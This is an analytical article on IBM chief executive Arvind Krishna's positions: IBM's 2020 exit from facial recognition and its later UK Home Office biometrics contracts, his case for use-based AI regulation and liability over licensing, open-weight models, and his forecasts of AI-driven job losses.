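# IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI regulation, jobs, AGI and open models

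## Who is Arvind Krishna, and why did IBM leave facial recognition?

Arvind Krishna is the chairman and chief executive of IBM, the American computer company. He became chief executive in April 2020, after about thirty years at the firm as an engineer and then an executive. According to the profile in Masters of Scale's June 2026 interview, *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, he helped create the first commercial wireless system, founded IBM's security software business and led the $34 billion purchase of Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses.

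IBM sells software, consulting and computer systems, almost entirely to organisations. It once made typewriters and personal computers for the public, but Krishna estimated in The Verge's *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans* that it had gone 30 years without any real consumer products.

Krishna often uses a few terms when he talks about AI. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Today's chatbots run on LLMs. A foundation model is a large general model that people can adapt to many tasks, and most current ones are or contain LLMs. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run on their own machines. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and their makers charge by the token. Artificial general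 intelligence (AGI) would be AI that can do about any mental task a capable person can, though there is no agreed definition or test for it.

In the June 2026 interview, Krishna said IBM was not going to be a hyperscaler, meaning a giant cloud company like Google or Microsoft, and was not a foundation model provider. IBM does publish its own foundation models, the Granite family, so he presumably meant that IBM's business is not selling such models. He described IBM's business as helping companies use each model safely and economically.

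IBM had an early lead in AI and lost it. Its Watson computer won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and the company then tried to turn Watson into a medical product. Krishna told Masters of Scale that IBM had built a monolithic application when it should have sold building blocks, had chosen perhaps the hardest field, health care, and had nobody who knew how to sell to doctors or deal with the US drug regulator. He described Watson to The Verge as "Right technology, wrong go-to-market approach." That slightly overrates the technology. In the same interview he called the deep learning systems of 2010 to 2022 "bespoke and fragile", because people had to label data by hand for each task and start again when the data changed. He estimates that work that once took 30 or 40 PhDs and 40 or 50 engineers six months now takes half a dozen people and a lot of computing power.

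### The letter of 8 June 2020

Krishna's first prominent act on AI policy as chief executive was to take IBM out of facial recognition. On 8 June 2020, two months into the job, he wrote to five Democrats in Congress: Senators Cory Booker and Kamala Harris, and Representatives Karen Bass, Hakeem Jeffries and Jerrold Nadler. Two weeks earlier, a white police officer in Minneapolis had killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests had spread across the country. Democrats introduced a police reform bill, the Justice in Policing Act, on the same day as the letter.

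*IBM takes a stand on race and bias* contains the full text of the letter, most of which is about subjects other than facial recognition. Krishna began with a 1953 note in which Thomas J. Watson Jr., then IBM's president, told employees that the company would hire people regardless of race. He then made proposals on police reform, responsible use of technology, and wider access to skills and education. He wanted more police misconduct cases in federal courts, a federal registry of misconduct, and changes to qualified immunity, the legal doctrine that shields officers from suits for damages. He also wanted Congress to expand P-TECH, an IBM-designed school model that combines a high school diploma with a free two-year degree, and to open federal Pell Grants to people in job training and in prison.

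Krishna addressed facial recognition under the second heading, writing that "IBM no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software." He did not define "general purpose". He separately said that IBM opposed the use of any technology, including other vendors' facial recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling, violations of basic human rights, or any purpose at odds with the company's principles.

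Krishna called for a national dialogue on "whether and how" police should use facial recognition, but did not ask Congress to ban it. He described AI as a powerful tool for keeping citizens safe and encouraged the use of body cameras and modern data analytics in policing.

IBM went further when speaking to reporters than Krishna had in his letter. Peters (2020), in *IBM will no longer offer, develop, or research facial recognition technology*, wrote for The Verge that the company would also stop developing and researching the technology. An IBM representative gave Axios a somewhat softer version for *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, saying the company would no longer "market, sell or update these products" but would support existing clients as needed. The representative also said that IBM had made its decisions over a period of months and had already informed customers. If so,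 IBM was planning its exit before Floyd's death, and the protests influenced when and how Krishna announced the decision more than the decision itself.

The technical complaint against the software was older. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, a test of programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph of the face. Meyer (2020) reports in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* that IBM's program had an error rate of 0.3% for lighter-skinned men and as much as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. These figures describe software from 2018 and don't show how accurate current systems are.

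They also concern a different task from identifying people by their faces, which is the police use that worries people most. The 2020 evidence on identification pointed the same way, though. AIwire's *IBM Halts Facial Recognition Sales* cited tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that found false matches were up to 100 times more likely for Asian and Black faces than for white ones, even though the best programs scored above 99.5% accuracy on standardised pictures such as passport photographs. A false match in a police search can put an innocent person under suspicion.

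IBM had tried to fix the problem before it left. Meyer noted that it released a data set of a million diverse faces in 2019 for training better systems. Krishna mentioned neither the studies nor the data set in the letter. He asked only that vendors and users of AI test it for bias, particularly in law enforcement, and that the results be open to audit. He said he objected to what people might do with the software, and better accuracy would not have resolved that objection, because a program that recognises everyone equally well is, if anything, more useful for mass surveillance.

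Nor was the objection new. In November 2019, before Krishna took over, Christina Montgomery and Ryan Hagemann had set out the company's policy in IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*. They already put mass surveillance and racial profiling off-limits. They also opposed blanket bans, on the principle that law should restrict risky uses rather than a whole technology, and they sorted the technology into three kinds:

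- Face detection finds that a picture contains a face, without saying whose.
- Facial authentication compares a face with one stored profile, as when a phone unlocks ("1-to-1").
- Facial matching searches for a face in a database of many people ("1-to-many").

Montgomery and Hagemann accepted that police had legitimate uses for one-to-many matching, such as finding missing children or locating suspects, provided that police forces published regular reports on it and a human checked the results. So IBM's view of the law changed little between November 2019 and June 2020, but the company stopped selling its own general facial recognition product.

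Two larger sellers followed within days. On 10 June Amazon barred police from using its Rekognition software for a year, and in 2021 it extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law on it. Both policies were still in force in 2023, when Mark Wilding checked with the companies for *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*. Amazon and Microsoft had kept their products for customers other than police, while IBM had dropped a product for all customers but police could still buy other things from it.

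Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, had argued earlier in 2020, in remarks that AIwire reprinted, that bans on facial recognition would do little to stop bad actors and would stop others from doing good things with the technology. He preferred to keep large vendors in the market because they have reputations to lose. Carlsson was talking about bans rather than IBM's exit, but his concern also applies to the exit, since advanced facial recognition remained easy to get from public cloud services after IBM left.

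It is hard to tell how much leaving facial recognition cost IBM, since Krishna gave no figure for lost sales. *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, a blog post annotating the letter, suggests that IBM was giving up some business but also avoiding lawsuits and boycotts and winning friends in government. IBM continued the letter's political advocacy. Christopher Padilla, its vice president for government and regulatory affairs, later wrote to urge Congress to pass the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act.

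### The UK biometrics contracts

A police contract first raised doubts about the promise within about two months. In August 2020, Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reported that Britain's interior ministry had hired IBM to work on a national police data service. IBM was to supply the interface and platform through which officers would reach police databases and search for matches, using a biometric algorithm that the Police National Database already had. By that description, IBM was building only the system around the matching software.

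Shepardson (2020), in *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*, reported for Reuters that IBM asked Washington a month later to limit exports of facial recognition systems to repressive regimes, with a focus on "one to many" systems. IBM called these the type "most likely to be used" for mass surveillance, racial profiling and other abuses.

Then, on 28 June 2023, the Home Office (2023) signed a much larger contract with IBM's British subsidiary for a platform that includes one-to-many face matching. Press reports differ on the price because the ministry first published the wrong figure, £65.66 million excluding VAT, the British sales tax. Four days later, the Home Office (2023) explained that this sum included VAT and that the value without it was £54,716,456.79, or just under $70 million at the time. The figure covers eight years. The initial term runs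 for five years, to June 2028, and the ministry can extend it by three more (Home Office, 2023).

The Home Office divided the work into five stages. The first two concern fingerprint searches for the police. In the third, the ministry moves its immigration records onto the platform and installs a face-matching algorithm there, which it called an "enabler" for police face matching. In the fourth, it adds other collections, including passport records. It described the fifth stage only as "Facial matching for law enforcement use-case." IBM provides the computing infrastructure and a "service bus", the layer that handles the workflow of each search and connects the matching engines to the systems that officials use. The ministry did not name the maker of the face algorithm in its notices.

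Wilding, who broke the story for Liberty Investigates and The Verge, asked IBM about the platform. IBM spokesman Imtiaz Mufti said the company still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition or support its use for mass surveillance or racial profiling. He said the platform helps police and immigration officers identify suspects from a database of fingerprints and photographs, and is "not capable of video ingest", a capability that a system would typically need to pick faces out of a crowd.

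Campaigners rejected this. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of being willing to "step over the body and memory of George Floyd" for a contract. Matt Mahmoudi, a technology researcher at Amnesty International, argued that one-to-many facial recognition is never compatible with human rights law and that IBM should therefore stop selling it.

IBM has a defence on the literal wording of the letter, since a platform built for one ministry is not a general-purpose product in the ordinary sense. But that defence depends on what "general purpose" means, and Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* found that an IBM policy paper used the phrase without specifically defining it. The article remarked that defining it in 2023 would look like moving the goalposts.

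The point about video is weaker than it sounds, because it only rules out live scanning of crowds. What British police call retrospective facial recognition needs only a still image. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) describes police taking an image from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media and comparing it with pictures of people under arrest.

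Using another company's algorithm would not settle the matter either, because Krishna's second commitment expressly covered other vendors' technology. The remaining question is whether searching a national database for a suspect's face counts as mass surveillance. Mahmoudi would object to the search whatever it was called, while IBM accepted such searches, with safeguards, in its 2019 paper. The contract fits that paper better than it fits the impression Krishna's letter left in 2020. It fits badly with what IBM told The Verge about ending development, unless that promise too covered only "general purpose" software. TechSpot found from web archives that IBM had apparently taken the letter off its site in early 2022, more than a year before the contract.

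The final stage of the 2023 plan has since become harder to trace. In July 2024, the Home Office invited separate bids for police face-matching software, according to Biometric Update's *UK publishes tender for police facial recognition*. By December 2025, it had chosen an algorithm from Idemia, a biometrics company, for a new national service. In March 2026, the minister Sarah Jones (2026) said in *Police: Biometrics*, a written answer to Parliament, that the government had committed £26 million and that police would test the service in the coming months. Neither the ministry's summary nor Jones's answer mentions IBM, and it is unclear whether the service will run on IBM's platform.

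IBM has continued to earn money from British biometric systems. In 2024 the Home Office paid it £6.03 million to maintain IBM software that the ministry's biometric systems still used (Home Office, 2024). BidSonar's *Home Office Biometric Systems* (2026) lists a further award of £4.87 million, published in May 2026, for licences and support. The British foreign ministry's services arm gave IBM a £5.84 million contract to support another biometric system until March 2028 (*Web Methods Managed Service, Software Maintenance and Support*, 2025). All three awards are for software upkeep, and none of the published descriptions mentions face matching.

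## What AI laws does Krishna want, and why do they protect open models?

IBM wants the law to restrict risky uses of AI rather than the technology itself, an approach it calls precision regulation and applied to facial recognition in a 2019 paper. Since 2023 Krishna has campaigned for this approach, for companies to be legally liable for harm their AI causes, and against requiring a government licence to develop a model. His opposition to licensing protects open-weight models. Developers who publish a model's weights cannot control what people do with them afterwards, so they could hardly promise a licensing authority that they would. Small developers might also be unable to afford the licensing process.

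### How precision regulation works

Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who ran IBM's Policy Lab in Washington and Brussels, gave the fullest account of the idea in IBM's *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* in January 2020, before Krishna became chief executive. Ginni Rometty was still running the company when *The next frontier in tech policy* (Brody and Carville, 2020) reported on IBM's campaign. Christina Montgomery presented the idea to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023. Her *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (Montgomery, 2023) compared AI to a wrench. People use wrenches to assemble desks and build aeroplanes, but the rules for those products have little to do with the wrench.

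Under the 2020 proposal, a company first works out its role. A "provider" contributes research, tools or access to a model, while an "owner" trains, runs or controls the model in commercial use. One company can be both. The company then quickly assesses the possible harm, based on the system's purpose, who will use it, how heavily they will rely on it and how much the system does without a human. If the risk is high, the company must assess it in detail, document the assessment, keep it for a minimum period and let auditors see it. The company's other duties grow with the risk.

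Montgomery contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants with systems that support decisions on credit, housing or employment. Suppose that one language model does both kinds of work: a restaurant guide runs it as a chatbot, and an employer uses it to rank job applicants. Put together, the 2020 paper and the 2023 testimony would give the two companies roughly these duties:

| Duty | Recommending restaurants | Screening job applicants |
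|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | A brief first look | A detailed assessment, on file and open to audit |
| Tell people | Make clear that they are talking to an AI system | Tell applicants about the AI and whether they can deal with a person instead |
| Explain results | Little or nothing | Explain how and why the system reached a recommendation, with its confidence and error rates |
| Test for bias | Basic checks for fairness and security | Tests before use, further tests during use, and an impact assessment |

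The employer has most of the extra obligations because it chose the risky use. It must also still follow ordinary discrimination law, whether a person or a program rejects an applicant.

IBM has not asked only for rules on how AI is used, though. Montgomery also asked Congress to make developers disclose how they built a model, how well it performs and what data they trained it on. This would be a rule about the technology, because a model has those properties before anyone applies it to restaurants or job applicants.

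The 2020 paper was also less strict than its list of duties suggests. Hagemann and Leclerc thought governments could rely on agreed standards to get companies to test for bias, without "new and potentially cumbersome" AI-specific requirements. Companies that voluntarily certified to those standards might get some protection from lawsuits. IBM didn't want a new regulator either. Writing in The Hill after the hearing, Montgomery argued that existing agencies should supervise AI in their own industries, because the Federal Railroad Administration, for example, knows railroads in a way that an agency devoted to AI would not.

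### Krishna's three requests

Krishna put his own name to the policy in an article of September 2023. Newspapers abroad reprinted it, among them the Philippine Daily Inquirer in Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023). He made three requests:

- "Regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms"
- "Make AI creators and deployers accountable, not immune to liability"
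- "Support open AI innovation, not an AI licensing regime"

The first amounts to precision regulation. Krishna gave biased lending, misinformation and threats to elections as examples of high-risk uses, and offered computer chips as a precedent. He wrote that governments have never licensed the invention of new chips, but do regulate when, where and how people use them. The comparison supports him less than it seems to, because the US government restricts exports of advanced AI chips partly according to how powerful they are, which is a rule about capability rather than use.

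Krishna went further on liability than much of his industry. He told POLITICO, in *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI* (2023), that people become more accountable when they are legally liable for what they create, and cited two thousand years of economic history as evidence. He said developers should be held responsible for flaws in their systems, and companies that deploy AI for using it badly. In the version of his article for American readers, but not the Philippine version, Krishna called Section 230 "a cautionary tale". Section 230 is the 1996 US law that shields websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

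He objected there to a broad shield that applies "irrespective of reasonable care". That wording is compatible with the 2020 idea of protecting companies that follow good standards. But Krishna did not tell POLITICO how lawmakers should enforce liability, which is the hardest part. If a screening tool keeps rejecting older applicants, for example, a court has to decide whether the developer built a flawed model or the employer misused a sound one.

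Liability would also cost IBM less than it would cost some of its rivals. Krishna admitted that IBM would face legal risk, but thought it limited because IBM mainly builds models for other companies, which have their own reasons to obey the law. By contrast, anyone can use ChatGPT. IBM had by then promised to cover business customers who faced claims that its generative AI had unintentionally infringed copyright, as Microsoft had earlier.

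### Licences, and dangers that come before any use

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified at the same hearing as Montgomery. According to the National Law Review, he instead suggested that companies should need a licence to operate and should run a series of tests before releasing new models. Fudzilla reported that a government agency would set the licensing rules, for systems "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". Under that plan, the model in the example above might need permission before either customer could have it, even though the restaurant guide's use was harmless.

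Krishna objected that licences would raise costs, disadvantage small companies and open-source developers, and entrench the few leading firms. He warned of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies end up steering the regulator. He has a point, because OpenAI and Microsoft, which also favoured licences, could afford to comply more easily than a university could. But a threshold like Altman's would exempt most small developers. Krishna's argument is stronger for large open-weight models, which could cross the threshold and whose makers could not meet any requirement to supervise users.

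A more serious weakness of use-based rules is that some dangers come from what a model can do before any company has chosen a use for it. If a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network, requiring impact assessments won't stop that person, who won't file one. Armitage (2023), in *IBM boss warns of dangers of AI*, quoted Krishna as saying that the misuse of AI for bioterrorism, cyberattacks and attacks on infrastructure was "a good topic to worry about". But Krishna called it "far-fetched" that AI systems might conspire to attack humans.

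IBM usually argues that rules about the technology become outdated. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2023), the company predicted that they would turn into "a whack-a-mole approach". Montgomery argued in The Hill that the law should act where AI touches people, because that is where it endangers society. Krishna wanted governments to find the people behind harmful uses and threaten them with "penalties, fines and criminal cases" (Business Insider India, 2023). This should deter a bank, but it would do little to deter a terrorist, who is already risking a long prison sentence.

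IBM's better reply is liability. A developer who expects to pay for foreseeable misuse has a reason to test a model before release, even if no official has to approve it. That may well be enough for ordinary harms, but it probably isn't for the worst ones, because the damage could exceed everything the developer owns and a court can only act after the harm has happened.

Both Montgomery and Krishna have accepted that governments need to know something about the models themselves. Montgomery told senators that Congress should ensure there are the skills and resources to regulate uses and "to understand emerging risks as well", American Banker reported. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring AI companies to share safety test results with the government before release. Krishna had no concerns about doing so, according to Storyboard18's *Having safeguards is better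 than having no guardrails*.

He was similarly relaxed in 2026 about US security reviews of new models. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he said such reviews would serve everybody well if officials decided "within a few days or a few weeks", but not if the reviews grew into a "bloated bureaucracy". On 2 June, in *IBM Statement on A.I. Executive Order*, Krishna (2026) applauded President Trump's order on AI and cybersecurity. The order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

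Ten days after Krishna's statement, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Krishna praised the order before this happened, so his praise does not show that he approves of what followed. His test of speed also leaves out whether the government can refuse a release, which is the difference between a licence and a review, and a fast refusal would still stop a release. IBM does not sell frontier models, so other companies bear most of this burden for now.

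### State laws, Europe and India

Krishna's requests have become less demanding since 2023, when he urged governments to "enact smart regulation now". He still argued for a risk-based approach at Davos in January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *State of Play* (2025). That April, the Daily Tribune (2025) in the Philippines quoted an IBM official making the same three requests in nearly the same words. But when reporters for Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025) asked him in October 2025 which AI rules the federal government should impose, he proposed none. He said existing laws on mail fraud, consumer abuse and consumer finance could be used against people who deliberately misuse AI.

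That answer covers only deliberate misuse. An employer whose screening tool is biased by accident has not committed mail fraud, and the testing and impact assessments in IBM's own proposals are meant to catch such accidental bias.

In the same interview he said there should be federal legislation, and that he was sorry Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to pause state AI laws had failed. Companies that sell nationwide have an obvious reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty. But a pause without a federal law to replace the state ones would also have removed some precision regulation. For example, a 2024 Colorado law required impact assessments for AI in high-risk decisions such as hiring, much as Montgomery had recommended. President Trump has since pushed to override state AI laws, with an executive order in December 2025 and a draft national framework in March 2026. National Law Review's *The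 Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) describes both. Krishna's comments to Axios suggest he would welcome the aim.

He was blunter about Europe on a visit to New Delhi. In IANS's *India ready to play a bigger role on global AI stage* (16 November 2026), he credited the Indian government with trying not to over-regulate. He said over-regulation had left Europe with "no ecosystem at all" and called it "the only place where they regulate so hard that innovation becomes hard". "No ecosystem at all" is an exaggeration, since Europe has AI companies, including Mistral in France, which publishes open-weight models.

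It is also odd to hear from the head of IBM, because IBM supported the design of the EU AI Act, the main European law on AI. The law bans a few uses, puts heavy duties on high-risk ones such as hiring, and places few requirements on most others. The restaurant guide and the employer would fare much as they do in the table above. IBM (2021) welcomed the risk-based approach in its reply to the first draft but asked for adjustments. When Senator John Kennedy asked Montgomery in 2023 what Congress should legislate, Montgomery brought up the EU law's list of banned uses, according to a transcript on Hygo News.

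A change in the law may reconcile the two. The final 2024 version added duties for makers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most powerful models, regardless of how customers use them. IBM had opposed that kind of rule from the start. Krishna may also accept the law's design but dislike the amount of paperwork. Both explanations are guesses, because he named no European rule in his remarks to IANS.

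India's approach fits his more recent views better. Its guidelines set out broad principles, recommend a review of existing laws for gaps and propose an AI safety institute. Rediff's *IBM CEO On AI's Job Impact And India's Quantum Leap* (2026) summarised his position as support for a "light-touch approach" and reported that IBM spends about $3 billion a year in India. That spending gives him a reason to be polite about the country's policies. But he did criticise what some Indians want from their government, telling IANS that bailouts and top-down industrial policy were "a dangerous path to go down" because they require the government to pick winners.

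### Open models

IBM has backed its arguments for open AI with an organisation and its own models. In December 2023 it launched the AI Alliance with Meta and more than 50 other founding members, including AMD, Intel, Oracle, the Linux Foundation and several universities. The group promotes open models, shared safety tests and open research. Meta's support for open models has since become less certain. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open release in 2024, but wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

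IBM publishes its Granite models under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell them without paying. The licence also disclaims the publisher's liability for damages as far as the law allows. Such disclaimers are normal for free software, and they do not bind an injured stranger who never agreed to them. Still, this one shows how Krishna's second and third requests are in tension. If courts made the creators of open models pay for whatever strangers did with them, few companies would publish any, and liability would cause the harm he fears from AI licensing. He has said that the law should judge creators by the context in which they develop AI. That suggests a lighter standard for open models but does not specify one.

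Krishna increasingly argues for open models on the basis of cost. In an article for Fortune (2025), he cited the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly trained a model for about $6 million, as proof that good AI did not need "massive, proprietary systems". By October 2026, according to Developpez.com's *Les modèles d'IA ouvert sont aussi performants à 90 %* (2026), he was saying that open-weight models cost 10% to 25% as much per token as frontier models, and asking why companies would pay ten times more.

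In November, Krishna predicted to the Indian broadcaster NDTV that open-weight models would process 80% of all tokens within three to five years, and large proprietary models the other 20%. EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026) noted that he seemed to lean towards three years. He gave no figure in the interview for open-weight models' current share, so it is hard to judge how big a change he expects. In January, Free Press Journal's *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna Calls For India’s AI Sovereignty At Davos* (2026) reported him as saying that smaller, specialised models already accounted for nearly 95% of consumption, but that isn't the open-weight share, because a small model can be proprietary.

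Open models are cheaper, so their share of spending would also be smaller than their share of tokens. If they handled 80% of tokens at 10% to 25% of the proprietary price, they would account for about 29% to 50% of total spending. Krishna's forecast could come true while OpenAI and Anthropic still earned most of the revenue.

Krishna's best evidence comes from a test on IBM's own systems. In *IBM CEO: rationing AI is a slow way to lose*, Krishna (2026) described how IBM used an open-weight model to run 3,000 AI agents at once. One task was to design hardware for quantum error correction, which fixes the frequent errors that quantum computers make. The open model achieved a 52-fold speedup for $26 in running costs, while a leading proprietary model achieved a 204-fold speedup for $299.

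The proprietary model cost about eleven and a half times as much and did about four times as well. The open model did much better per dollar, but a company needs only one final design, and $273 is a trivial sum to save on a chip. Krishna likewise would use the $26 run to explore hundreds of early candidates and pay the $299 to finish the chip. This is sensible advice, and he deserves credit for publishing a result in which the proprietary model did better. But the result is in tension with his October claim that open models perform almost as well, and a single task on IBM's own machines cannot show how often the cheaper model is good enough.

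He also argues that companies gain by running models themselves. He wrote that AI agents read about 600 words for every word they write, and that most of that text is repeated. IBM's system keeps what a model has already read in a cache and sends each new request to a machine that holds the relevant text. Together with other improvements, this let the same hardware do seven times more work. Proprietary suppliers also give discounts for repeated text, but they can change their prices at any time, while a company that owns its system keeps the savings.

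None of this answers the safety objection to open models, which is that nobody can recall them. A company can withdraw a proprietary model from its own service, as Anthropic had to in June 2026, or block a customer who misuses it. But people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep them for good and train away the safeguards. Krishna's 2023 article counted security among the benefits of openness, and outside researchers can find flaws more easily in a model they can inspect, but they can't make everyone install the fix. A stronger reply is that open models have tended to trail the best proprietary ones, so a dangerous ability should usually appear first in a model that its maker can still control. That gives governments and companies some warning, though perhaps only months, and is a reason to test powerful open models before release.

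The Republican chairs of two House committees have a different worry. In a report covered by The Record in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), they called American companies' growing use of Chinese open models a security risk. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Krishna told NDTV that China was about six months ahead in open-weight models, so Chinese models could process many of the tokens in his forecast. A company can run such a model on its own machines without sending any data to China, but it could still miss a weakness that the maker had hidden in the weights. The chairs also recommended building up American open models, which would suit IBM well.

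IBM has money at stake in most of this. According to a note above the November article in Fortune, IBM sells the "AI operating layer" that Krishna recommends, including its watsonx software and Red Hat's products, and helped build the open-source caching project he cites. The layer assigns each job to a model, so it is worth more when customers have many cheap models to choose from. At Davos, Krishna predicted that even the largest models would become commodities, according to NDTV. Precision regulation would also help sales, because companies would have to document and monitor their risky uses of AI. Krishna wrote that the layer "keeps the record a regulator will one day ask for".

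## How many jobs does Krishna think AI will replace?

On 1 May 2023 Krishna told Bloomberg that IBM expected to pause or slow hiring for jobs that AI might soon do. He meant back-office jobs, such as those in human resources, which do not deal with customers. About 26,000 people at IBM had such jobs, and he could easily see 30% of them, or 7,800, "getting replaced by AI and automation over a five-year period" (Ford, 2023, *IBM's CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*).

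The 7,800 figure was a forecast, not an announcement of layoffs. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that part of any reduction would come from not replacing people who left. That August, Krishna said on CNBC that the press had "slightly misquoted" him. As Confino (2023) reported in *IBM CEO who plans hiring pause for 7,800 jobs due to A.I.*, he explained that 5% to 6% of staff leave in a normal year and that IBM would not refill those back-office jobs for five years. If 5% to 6% of the remaining staff left each year without being replaced, the back office would shrink by between 5,900 and 6,900 people in five years. IBM would have to cut the other one or two thousand jobs in some other way, such as by moving people to different work.

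Much of the press reported the forecast as job cuts. ITPro's *IBM CEO in damage control mode after AI job loss comments* described it as an announced plan to cut nearly 8,000 staff, and by 2025 People Matters' *IBM fires 8,000 for AI efficiency* described it as a mass firing that had already happened. IBM did lay people off in early 2023, but it told CRN that it would cut 1% to 1.5% of its workforce because it had spun off Kyndryl, its infrastructure services business, and sold health-care assets (CRN's *IBM Earnings*). Ford put those cuts at about 5,000 people and noted that IBM had also hired about 7,000 in the first quarter.

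Krishna expected AI to take over letters confirming that someone works at IBM and the paperwork for moving employees between departments. He thought that within ten years it probably would not replace the work of evaluating the make-up and productivity of the workforce. *Today's workforce should prepare to work hand in hand with A.I.* (Krishna, 2023), published two weeks before the Bloomberg interview, gave his first public example, a trial in which IBM went from 700 people doing one largely manual kind of human resources work to fewer than 50. The others kept their jobs and, he wrote, now had more time for career guidance and support for managers.

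Krishna also argued that rich countries had little choice but to use AI for routine work. Bove (2023) reported in February that he expected AI to take over clerical work and help avert a labour shortage. In May he told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that, with working-age populations falling, having people do routine tasks that AI could do was "not an option" (Mollman, 2023, *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna points to declining populations to calm fears*). By August he was calling AI "the only answer we got". Confino compared his claim about populations with World Bank data and found that working-age populations were falling in Japan, South Korea, Britain and China, while the number of workers in the United States had been flat since 2020.

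A shortage of workers is a good reason to want higher productivity, but countries can also address it by admitting more immigrants or raising the retirement age. The shortage also does little to help a payroll clerk who loses a job to AI if the country is short of nurses, because the clerk would have to retrain as a nurse to fill one of those jobs.

### From IBM's back office to the whole economy

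Krishna has since made three more estimates, and only one of them is about the same kind of job.

| When | Estimate | Period | Whose jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 30%, or 7,800 jobs | Five years | IBM's 26,000 back-office staff |
| December 2025 | Up to 10% | "The next couple of years" | Everyone employed in the US |
| June 2026 | About 30% | "Within a few years" | The roughly 20% of a company's staff who run its operations |
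| November 2026 | 10% to 20% | A decade | Jobs in general, with no country named |

He gave the December 2025 estimate to The Verge and said the losses would be "very concentrated in certain areas". The US has roughly 160 million workers, so his estimate amounts to as many as 16 million people. He gave the latest estimate at a meeting with journalists in New Delhi, according to Business Standard's *IBM invests $3 bn yearly in India* (2026).

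The November 2026 numbers imply slower change than the December 2025 one, even though they look more alarming. Ten per cent in two years is 5% a year, while 10% to 20% in ten years is 1% to 2% a year. This shift is odd after a year in which AI agents improved so quickly, and Krishna did not explain it. He may have become more cautious about how fast companies change, which would fit his remark in New Delhi that the effects would take a decade and not a year. Or he may have been thinking of the whole world, including countries where labour is cheap and there is less to gain by automating it. "Up to 10%" is also hard to prove wrong, because 2% would satisfy it.

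In June 2026, Krishna gave an estimate that can be compared with his 2023 one. He told Masters of Scale that about 20% of a company's staff run its operations, in areas such as compliance, accounts payable and procurement, and that he would not be surprised if companies stopped needing about 30% of those staff. He said he had made the same statement before and was "actually still consistent."

Thirty per cent of 20% is 6% of all staff, which would be about 15,900 jobs at IBM's size at the end of 2025. The 7,800 jobs in the 2023 forecast were 3% of the 260,000 people whom Bloomberg said IBM employed. Krishna kept the 30% but applied it to 20% of staff instead of 10%. He may have been describing companies in general, or counting more kinds of work as operations. The deadline may also have moved, because the 2023 forecast ends in 2028 and "a few years" from June 2026 could easily be later. IBM's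 published workforce figures do not separate back-office staff, so outsiders cannot check how much of either forecast has come true.

All four estimates count the jobs that AI displaces, without subtracting any new ones. Krishna expects the total number of jobs to grow. On his June figures, a company that loses 6% of its total staff, all from operations, has to expand the 80% who work outside operations by more than 7.5% to end up larger than it started.

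### Why he expects more jobs overall

Krishna's case for growth is mainly about software. If AI lets developers work faster, software becomes cheaper to write, and more products become worth building. Those products bring in revenue at a reasonable margin, so the company hires more developers to make them.

IBM would not build a product that needed 14 developers for a year but would earn only enough to pay for 11. If each developer becomes 40% more productive, ten can do the work, so IBM can build the product at a profit and create ten jobs. But an existing product that kept 14 developers busy now needs only ten as well, so the total number of developer jobs rises only if new products add more jobs than existing ones lose.

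Krishna told Masters of Scale that one could take a 40% gain in productivity to mean "you need 40% fewer developers", then argued against that conclusion. With that gain, IBM could do the same work with 29% fewer developers, because ten could do the work of 14. It would need more developers than it started with only if it produced over 40% more software. Krishna told The Verge that "the amount of work is infinite", but customers will pay for only a limited amount of software, even if people could write an unlimited amount.

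The argument works much less well for the back office. A company does not want more payslips just because they have become cheaper. Krishna therefore has a sound reason to expect fewer clerks and more programmers, and he has held to it for years. Later in 2023 he said of IBM's programmers, "I don't intend to get rid of a single one", and promised to hire more. ITPro objected that KPMG, the accounting firm, thought AI could automate up to 26% of programmers' tasks. Krishna would probably accept that estimate, since he said in New Delhi that AI was already generating nearly half of IBM's code and that programmers would tell AI what to write. But he disputes that fewer tasks per product means fewer programmers.

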